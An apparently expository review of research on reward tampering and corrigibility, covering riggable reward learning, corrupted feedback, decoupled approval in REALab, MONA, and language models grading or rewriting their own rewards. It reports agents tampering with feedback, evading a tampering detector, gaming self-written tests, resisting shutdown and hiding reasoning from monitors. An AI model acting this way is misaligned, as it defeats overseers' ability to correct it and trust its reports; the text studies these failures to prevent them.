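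If operators suspect the controller itself, the random signal used as a watermark must come from a separate source and join the command after the command has left the controller. Otherwise the controller could read the watermark and fake the response to it. With this arrangement, operators have to protect that source and its connection to the actuator instead of every sensor.

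## What it means for a reference to be outside a system's influence

Suppose the designers of an AI agent tell it to maximise the reward function that somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can open the envelope, but it can't change what the person wrote. If they instead tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write an easy one itself. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, add a third instruction: maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

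Under the third instruction, the agent can reach the envelope but cannot influence the reference. Locking up the paper is therefore only one way to protect a reference, and a definition of influence has to cover the others.

### Influence as a path

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A system influences a quantity if a chain of arrows, all pointing forwards, leads from one of the system's actions to that quantity. When the reward function is whatever the envelope will contain, the path runs from the agent's action to the paper, then to the reward function, and then to the agent's score. With last hour's envelope, no arrow leads from the agent's actions back to the writer.

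*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states that if a causal graph has no path from a decision to an outcome, the outcome doesn't depend on the agent's choice of policy. The presence of a path doesn't prove that there is influence, because an arrow only permits an effect. For example, a graph can have an arrow from a suggestion box to company policy even if the managers never read the suggestions.

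The same graphs show where an agent could have an incentive to control a quantity. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an agent that makes a single decision can have this incentive only if a path runs from the decision through the quantity to the agent's score. Otherwise, either the decision can't change the quantity or the quantity can't change the score. If there is such a path, the agent has the incentive in at least one model that fits the graph. In that model, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is zero. The score then equals the decision, and the agent can change the score only by changing the quantity.

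A designer can cut the path from the agent's actions to the reference, so that the agent can't influence the reference, or the path from the reference to the score, so that the agent has no incentive to influence it.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues cut the path before it reaches the reference. Their agent learns its reward function while acting on it. Its *history*, *h*, lists every action it has taken and every observation it has received. An *environment*, μ, is a full description of how the world would respond to any actions. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that assigns a probability to each possible environment. A *learning process*, ρ, is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions, *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ). Here *R* is a whole reward function, not a single score as in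 the earlier training formula.

This definition is loose enough to include an agent that writes its own orders. Because the history contains the agent's actions, a path generally runs from the policy through the history to the reward function. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probabilities of reward functions in each environment, such that for every *R* and *h*

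*P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ *P*(*R* | η, μ) *P*(μ | *h*, ξ).

The last factor is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each environment once the agent has seen *h*.

The weaker property concerns averages. Reward functions have averages just as numbers do: half of one plus half of another is a reward function that pays the mean of the two. Write the average after a history as

*E*(*h*) = Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*.

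The process is *unriggable* if

Σ_h *P*(*h* | π, ξ) *E*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π, and if this remains true from any point partway through a history.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substitute the first formula into the other two and add up over all histories. Posteriors always average out to the prior, whatever the agent does, so the result is

Σ_μ *P*(μ | ξ) Σ_R *P*(*R* | η, μ) *R*,

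and π has dropped out. An agent can choose which evidence to collect, but it can't expect in advance that honest evidence will push its probabilities in a particular direction.

A process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a drug that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a drug that has no effect on average but may still help half the patients and harm the other half.

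### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and permanently adopts the answer. The child can earn a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, *B*, and 1 under the doctor reward function, *D*, because banking is the easier way to earn reward. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

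| What the child expects | After asking the mother | After asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | *B* or *D*, half each | *B* or *D*, half each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | *B* or *D*, half each | *B* or *D*, half each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | *B* | *D* | Riggable |

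If the parents agree, there is a fact about the family that the child can learn from either parent. The rule η assigns *B* to the world where both say banker and *D* to the world where both say doctor.

In the second row no such rule exists. Consider the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother makes the child certain of *B*, and asking the father makes the child certain of *D*. This world is still possible after either answer, so η would have to assign it both *B* and *D* with certainty, which is impossible. The child cannot make banking more likely, but in some worlds the choice of which parent to ask decides the career.

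In the third row the child picks a career by picking a parent, and an agent that maximises reward would ask the mother.

### Why a steady average is not enough

An agent can still profit from an unriggable process, even though the child in the second row gains nothing by choosing one parent over the other. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Whatever it does, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, and leaving out draws, the agent's average reward is 0.5 if it plays to win without swapping and nearly 1 if it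 swaps and loses on purpose.

The average ignores which reward function goes with which situation. The swap leaves the 50% alone and reverses the pairing.

Theorem 4 in the same paper seems to show that the weaker property, unriggability, is enough. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments with its own prior, that gives the same chances of every observation and the same average reward function after every complete history. An agent that maximises expected reward would behave identically under both. The theorem holds because the designer has so much freedom in choosing the rule η. A deterministic environment fixes the response to every sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes, so there are usually more environments than histories. The designer can then assign a reward function to each environment so that the averages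 match those of the original process. Only a difference between the averages under two policies could prevent this, and an unriggable process has no such difference.

For the child in the second row, one solution is to assign 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* to the world where both parents say banker, 1.5*D* − 0.5*B* to the world where both say doctor, and 0.5*B* + 0.5*D* to the two worlds where they disagree. If the mother says banker, the father's answer is still open, and the average of 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* and 0.5*B* + 0.5*D* is *B*. But the reward function for two bankers gives a reward of 14.5, more than either career, and it corresponds to nothing either parent said. The theorem guarantees that an unriggable process can be treated as learning about some fact, but that fact may be one nobody meant to teach. The theorem also applies to the chess player, which keeps losing deliberately.

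A more basic fault of a riggable process is that it can lead an agent to choose a policy when another is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. Asking her earns 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him earns 1, so the child asks her, even though asking him would score a point higher under both *B* and *D*.

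By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages.

An unriggable process can't make a policy optimal if another policy is sure to beat it under every reward function. For each reward function, we can set a pass mark between the better policy's worst result and the worse policy's best. The better policy's expected reward is then above the average pass mark, and the worse policy's is below it. That average depends only on the average reward function, which no policy can change, so it is the same for both policies, and the better one has the higher expected reward. The argument still holds under relabelling, which preserves averages.

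If the process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different average reward functions. We can relabel the reward functions so that each one gives the first action 1 point less than the second. For example, the average that follows the first action could give 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, while the average that follows the second action could give −1 for the first and 0 for the second. The agent then gets 1 by taking the first action and 0 by taking the second, so it takes the first, even though every reward function ranks it lower.

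### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of the parents' example, in a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 under *B*, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under *D*. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent remains evenly split between the two reward functions.

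The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if it asked her as its reward function. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
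|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but its reward function becomes *B* only if her answer is in its history. It therefore takes four extra moves to go and ask her. This is the sacrifice from Theorem 7, since going straight to the money is better under both reward functions.

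In the second row, the agent avoids asking either parent because both would switch it to *D*, which yields little reward. It stays undecided and counts half of the money's 10 points, minus the penalty for one move, though the money is worth nothing under the correct reward function. In the third row, the agent saves two moves by asking the father. It earns 5.2 when the parents agree, but when they disagree it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 2.45.

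Anyone could work out these results by hand, so the experiments illustrate the definitions and don't measure how often larger systems would rig their own learning. The 2.45 figure also depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father had been the authority, the standard agent would have been right every time.

### Making any process uninfluenceable

The counterfactual agent comes from a recipe that works for any learning process, including a riggable one. The designer chooses a default policy π₀, such as walking straight to the mother or staying switched off. For each environment, the agent works out what history the default would have produced and which reward function the original process would then have delivered:

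*P*(*R* | η, μ) = Σ_h *P*(*h* | π₀, μ) *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ).

The right-hand side contains the environment and the default policy, but not the policy the agent actually follows. It therefore defines a valid rule η, and the resulting process is uninfluenceable. This is the formula for the third envelope. A similar construction for forecasting systems is called a counterfactual oracle.

The agent now needs to know what would have happened had it followed the default policy. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue that it can learn to estimate this if the same stable causal mechanisms operate in both the actual and the hypothetical case. They also warn that the agent may ignore an actual correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. This could easily happen when people are correcting something the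 agent did.

Even when a system can't influence the reference, it can also still influence the person the reference came from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it, and he would hate the life once he became one. Without the AI system, he would keep the ambition. A system that serves the wishes he would have had without it therefore pushes him into poetry, which changes his wishes.

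### Removing the motive

Everitt and colleagues also analyse designs that cut the path after the reference, which leave the agent able to change its reward function but with nothing to gain from doing so. An ordinary planning agent maximises

Σ *R*ₜ(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *R*ₜ is the reward function in force at that time. A path runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's score, so rewriting the function can pay. *Current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, replaces this with

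Σ *R*ₖ(*s*ₜ),

where *k* is the present moment.

At time *k* the agent reads its current reward function, *R*ₖ. It predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to, scores all of them with *R*ₖ, however far ahead they lie, and takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step it reads the reward function again, which somebody may have changed, and repeats the calculation. An action at time *k* comes too late to alter *R*ₖ, and no later reward function is used to score the plans at time *k*.

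Even after this change, the agent can have a motive to keep its current reward function in place if it foresees that a new one would make it act differently later. Removing this motive requires the agent to plan as if it will keep following its current reward function, even when a change to that function is predictable.

Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. Two squares let the agent switch the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. A current-reward agent that foresees its own changes avoids both the user and the switches and keeps collecting rocks. A current-reward agent that ignores future changes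 doesn't avoid the user or seek out the switches, so the user corrects its reward function when it passes, and it then collects diamonds.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to choose between the two current-reward designs based on whether protection or correction matters more. Their proof for the indifferent agent assumes that the reward function depends on the state of the world and not on later versions of itself, and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

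*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the current-reward idea into a training method. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It scores the behaviour of both using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. In four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with this method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained without it pursued spurious bonuses.

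The guarantee depends on the agent's current estimate of a policy's value. If that estimate is never off by more than ε, the filter never admits an experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε. To get a good estimate, the agent first needs some experience free of tampering. In one grid task, 300 steps of practice in a safe version were enough in every run, but without any practice the filter gave no protection. If the estimate already rewards the wrong thing, the filter will not block more of it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing program that learned to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. They also warn that a bad initial estimate can become entrenched, as with the agent that avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

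### A reference that people can correct

Designers often discover that a reward function is wrong only after a system has started acting on it. They then need to change the reference, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which lets people do this while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". People correct a system in response to what they see and hear, and the system's actions affect both. For the process to be unriggable, the effects of every policy on those corrections would have to cancel out on average, at every point in every history. The alternative is to settle a great deal in advance, since even a rule as simple as asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can't stretch.

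Refusing all corrections is unsafe. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand, but at +100 once he believes the theories. A system that serves his current wishes gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that sticks to his initial wishes leaves him alone unless he was already a believer when it started. In that case, it keeps showing him theories and draws him back if he stops believing, an effect they call *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because Bob, as a believer, would ask for more theories. They compare eight ways to choose which of a person's changing wishes should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

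One reply is to treat a correction as evidence about the reference instead of a change to it. The reference is what people really want, and their corrections help the agent learn what that is. Under assumptions much like those for the indifferent agent, Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent's only possible motive for influencing the corrections is to make them more informative. This is usually welcome, though it could lead an agent to interrogate people against their will.

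But the agent needs a model of how people's words and actions relate to their wishes. It can't learn this model from experience, because it never observes the wishes themselves, so the designers have to supply it. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as noise.

It may also dismiss corrections once it becomes confident. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) summarises the off-switch game, in which an agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent accepts a request to shut down because the request is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Suppose that carrying on is either good or bad by the same amount, and that the person makes the wrong call 10% of the time. If the agent is 80% sure that carrying on is good, a shutdown request lowers this to 31%, and it stops. If it is 95% sure, the request lowers this only to 68%, and it carries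 on. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model where agents learn a person's preferences by observation. As they become certain of those preferences, they stop accepting supervision from a person who is not perfectly rational.

This reply also doesn't cover wishes that people are still forming, perhaps on the system's advice, because there is no earlier fact for the agent to discover.

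The other main reply is to let people change the reference and make the agent indifferent to the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, present several ways to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to alter the event's probability. Designers can easily make an agent too indifferent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a designer can always make an agent indifferent to something by removing every reward from the model it plans with, but this also removes the agent's reason to do its job.

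Hudson's version starts with an agent that must reach a target by crossing a square where it may receive a shutdown request. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses the request. If the designers forbid refusal, it detours to press a button that disables requests. If they reward shutdown instead, it tries to trigger a request.

Hudson first gives the agent a way to refuse any update to its goal without effort, so any effort spent blocking updates is wasted. The new goal then scores each action by how well the agent would achieve its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent receives this score when it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the direct route scores 10, the detour scores 9 and the bonus is 0.1. Going directly and accepting updates earns 10.1, while going directly and refusing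 earns 10, and taking the detour and accepting earns 9.1.

Hudson tested the method in grid tasks, and it produced the intended behaviour. With language models, Hudson put the idea only in the prompt, which sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid shutdown by a monitor. The method gives a system no reason to avoid blocking an update when blocking it has no downside for the system, so people would have to build the update channel so that disrupting it has at least a slight downside.

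Under this second reply, the process is still riggable by the formal definition, because the agent's behaviour affects which corrections people make. The agent gains nothing from steering those corrections, but it may do so by accident, and it won't try to stop anyone else from steering them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn its reward function by an uninfluenceable process and would be indifferent to changes in that process. It could then plan for what people might turn out to want. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. This arrangement protects the reward function but not the information it receives. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

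## Learning from feedback that the learner can corrupt

The self-driving car with the GPS bug has the right goal but receives a false report that it has arrived. Engineers could fix that one bug, but *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) assumes that they can never fully protect feedback from the agent, because the agent and the source of its feedback are part of the same physical world. The paper's main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to predict and please, and the ratings rise. In another example, an AI runs a trading firm whose assets are hard to value, and it finds small changes to the profit calculation that make the profit look larger. The owners could expose this by regularly selling everything, but that would be expensive.

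The premise that a learner can corrupt its feedback is partly a forecast. Kumar and colleagues grant that in many current uses of reinforcement learning, the agent cannot influence its feedback. A simulated game keeps its score outside the simulated world, and a robotics lab can keep the computers that calculate rewards away from the robot. They expect such separation to become rarer as systems take on important tasks that people have to judge. An assistant that talks to its own rater has no such separation, so its designers need to know what it can still learn.

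### A model of false rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in mathematical form. An agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which the agent cannot change and never sees. It sees only

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)).

The *corruption function* *C*ₛ can differ from state to state, and in an uncorrupted state it leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so *C*ₛ turns every true reward there into 1. The measure of an agent's failure is its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start.

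If the corruption can take any form, no way of learning is safe. Any world has a mirror image in which each true reward *R*(*s*) is replaced by 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false.

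To make the task easier, Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most *q* states are corrupt and that the designers may have made some others safe, such as the lab. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common outside the safe states. Even then, an agent that sees only the reward of its present state can miss nearly all the reward it could get. Suppose six states show rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and two of them may be corrupt. An agent that trusts these numbers settles in the state that shows 1. But it would see the same numbers if that state were really worth 1/6 and the state showing 1/6 were really worth 1, in which case it would get 5/6 less reward than it could at every step.

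An agent that knows rewards may be false has the same problem, even if it treats them only as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. After visiting every state, it will still rate one highest, and in some world that fits the evidence, that state's reward is corrupt. Further visits don't help, because the agent gets evidence about a state, such as being in the shower, only while it is in that state.

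### Reports from other states

The agent is better off if it can learn about one state while in another. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. A corrupt state may give false reports about itself and the other state.

| What the agent can learn | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward of its present state | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
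| The rewards of both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt.

More generally, and by the same logic, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if each state's reward is visible either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, at most *q* of the reports are false, so the true ones form a majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that the suspicious agent's average regret then falls to zero. A safe state is an anchored channel, but the majority vote works even if nobody knows which channels are sound.

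Such reports could come from a supervisor who carefully evaluates past situations once the robot is back in the lab, or from stories, which can teach the robot what people value and which it can hear almost anywhere. Everitt and colleagues think both sources could meet the condition under reasonably realistic assumptions. They are less hopeful about an agent that learns by watching an expert act, because the expert's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

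The guarantee holds only if whether a report is false depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, as with a sensor that fails in the shower. If people misjudge something in the same way everywhere, every state is corrupt at once and the majority is wrong. The designers also need to know *q* or which states are safe, and the agent must be able to recover from any move it makes while exploring. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical method. Its proof uses an agent that moves at random, and for ten states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound on the learning time is about 21 billion steps.

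When an agent has no reports from elsewhere, it can reduce the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that looks at every state and then picks at random among those with high observed rewards, instead of taking the highest. Under the same easy conditions, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. The agent usually avoids corrupt states because states with truly high rewards greatly outnumber them, so the method fails where high rewards are rare.

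### Rating one action while carrying out another

The 2017 model covers only rewards. Kumar and colleagues extended it to a *corrupt feedback decision process*, which allows any kind of feedback. At each step the agent acts and sends the supervisor a query. The supervisor's answer then passes through a corruption function, which can depend on the query, the answer and the state the action produced. The designers judge the agent by a true reward that is not used in its training.

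The query can be about an action that the agent isn't taking. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a training method on this. *Approval* is a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its later consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the best-rated action at each step. *Decoupled approval* works as follows:

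1. The agent's policy draws an action at random, according to its current probabilities, and the agent carries it out.
2. The policy independently draws another action from the same probabilities. The supervisor rates this one.
3. The rating reaches the training program through a channel that the action carried out may have altered.
4. The training program makes the *rated* action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

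In ordinary approval training, the supervisor rates the action that the agent carries out.

Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, but carrying out B adds 5 to any rating given at that moment.

| Carried out | Rated | If B inflates every rating | If B inflates only ratings of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 6 | 1 |
| B | B | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary feedback produces only the rows where the two actions match, so A scores 1 and B scores 5, and the agent learns to do B. With decoupled feedback, all four rows occur. If the agent carries out each action half the time, A averages (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 and B averages (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. Both averages are too high, but they differ by the true amount, 1. If the agent carries out B with probability *p*, A averages 1 + 5*p* and B averages 5*p*, so the difference is 1 for any *p*.

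Decoupling spreads the inflation evenly over both actions, so it cancels like a generous rater's extra point for every attempt. Write *V*(*k*) for the rating that the rated action *k* deserves and *c* for the corruption. The expected update is then proportional to

E[(*V*(*k*) + *c*) ∇ log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[*V*(*k*) ∇ log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇ log π(*k*|*s*)].

The last factor is always zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so their changes sum to zero. This leaves the update that uncorrupted ratings would have given. The corruption can be split into a separate term only because the rated action is drawn independently of the action carried out, much as the engineer's random nudges to the furnace had to be independent of the weather.

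The corruption still adds noise. In the example, each rating is inflated by 0 or 5, depending on a random draw independent of the action being rated. After 100 ratings of each action, the estimate of the true difference, which is 1, has a typical error of about 0.35. The supervisor's job also gets harder because it includes rating actions whose results nobody will see. Uesato and colleagues assume that these ratings are accurate before any corruption.

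### When the inflation stays with the action

Decoupled feedback fails in the case shown in the last column of the table, where B inflates only ratings of B. A then receives an average rating of 1 and B an average of 2.5, so training favours the wrong action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. An example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is a good thing.

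The failure depends on how often the agent already does B. If the agent does B with probability *p*, B scores 5*p* and A scores 1, so B scores higher only if *p* is above 0.2. An agent that starts below that level learns to do B less, and one that starts above it learns to do B more. Uesato and colleagues concede that many real forms of corruption would violate their assumption, but suspect the method can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step. That is true in this example, but B has to be rarer when the inflation is larger, and with an inflation of 100 the threshold falls to 1%.

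*Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, can fail in a subtler way even when B inflates all ratings equally. Suppose the policy chooses B nine times in ten during the first half of training, both for carrying out and for rating, and only one time in ten during the second half. A's rating is one point higher than B's in each half, at 5.5 against 4.5 in the first and 1.5 against 0.5 in the second. But B averages 4.1 over all of training and A only 1.9, because most of B's ratings come from the first half, when inflation was common, and most of A's come from the second.

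The two draws are independent at every step, but the changing policy makes them correlated over time. Giving more weight to ratings of actions that were unlikely to be rated corrects this, and in this example it brings the averages back to 3.5 and 2.5. Uesato and colleagues tested the correction on a similar two-action problem with an inflation of 10, in 100 runs from random starting points. The agent clearly preferred the right action in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none with ordinary approval.

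### Apples and movable blocks

The researchers tested the method in a richer setting using REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores the supervisor's number as the distance between two blocks. The agent learns from whatever distance it finds, but it can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Depending on which block it moves, it falsifies either the next reading or all later ones.

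In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Besides Q-learning, they tested *policy gradient* training, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly.

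| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

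The agent that learned from the blocks' rewards ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks. Training on approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering. Agents trained this way looked only one step ahead, so they made no detours to reach a block, but they grabbed one if it lay on their way to an apple. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half. With policy gradient training, it lowered the tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that received the true reward directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks.

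The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the reward when it detected tampering and ended the episode if its confidence was high enough. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

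These results are averages over only two training runs per method, and the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true reward, so its ratings were close to ideal. In a second task, plain approval alone reduced tampering to 1%, and decoupling did not reduce it further. The simulated supervisor in that task penalised tampering, while the supervisor in the main task did not take it into account. Decoupling may therefore matter most when supervisors can't recognise tampering.

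Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a "unit test", a basic check that a design should pass before anyone relies on it. People should be very wary of a design that fails, but one that passes could still tamper in the real world, where there are many more ways to do it. The agents in REALab could finish their tasks without noticing the blocks, and the researchers had to place them close enough for the agents to discover tampering at all. An assistant, by contrast, can't do its job without dealing with the person who rates it.

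### From blocks to language models

Later work adopted the one-step approval more than the independent draw. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming task and then code that passes them. The model earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, the second reward also reinforced the test-writing step, so the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. MONA trained each step only on its own reward. The model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on tests it had not written. In a grid world, an ordinary agent learned to push a box in front of a camera so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

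MONA removes the incentive to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in a later one. It doesn't help when a single action earns an undeserved reward, which decoupled approval addresses. The approval also has to be decided before the action's results are known. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what a frozen copy of the model went on to do, the model learned to exploit the copy. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

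A language model that grades its own work is nearly the purest case of self-aggrandizing feedback, because the grade inflates only the answer being graded. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models under three conditions: with no self-grade, with a self-grade that did not affect the reward, and with a self-grade that was the reward. When the self-grade was the reward, one model soon gave itself about 0.95 on a summarising task, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20.

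Africa and Ting call the second condition decoupled, but they use the word differently from Uesato and colleagues. They ignored the corruptible grade and rewarded the model by comparing its output with a reference summary, so the reward was anchored, whereas Uesato and colleagues had to rely on the corrupted ratings. The self-grades were still inflated when they didn't affect the reward. On summaries, they exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they determined the reward. Developers who used such grades for another purpose, such as deciding whether to release a model, would still overestimate its performance.

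Language models that learn milder tricks can also go on to edit the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review stresses that the series of tasks was artificial and that ordinary training may not produce the same behaviour.

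### Writing the answers that people compare

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. The model writes several answers to a question, people choose the best one, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Even if the people are careful and free of outside influence, they only compare answers written by the model being trained.

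In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed how this can reinforce a habit that no rater wants. They trained a model to answer questions containing the words "can you" in two ways. About half the time it wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI", and otherwise a poor one that didn't. Another language model, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

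When two answers were otherwise alike, the stand-in rater preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model was trained on preferences that recorded only which answer won, not whether the quality or the word had decided it. It learned to favour the word, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. After further training, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues also tried nine other habits, including sexist claims, praise for Coca-Cola and a wish to keep existing. They didn't run the full training on these, but picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplified all nine.

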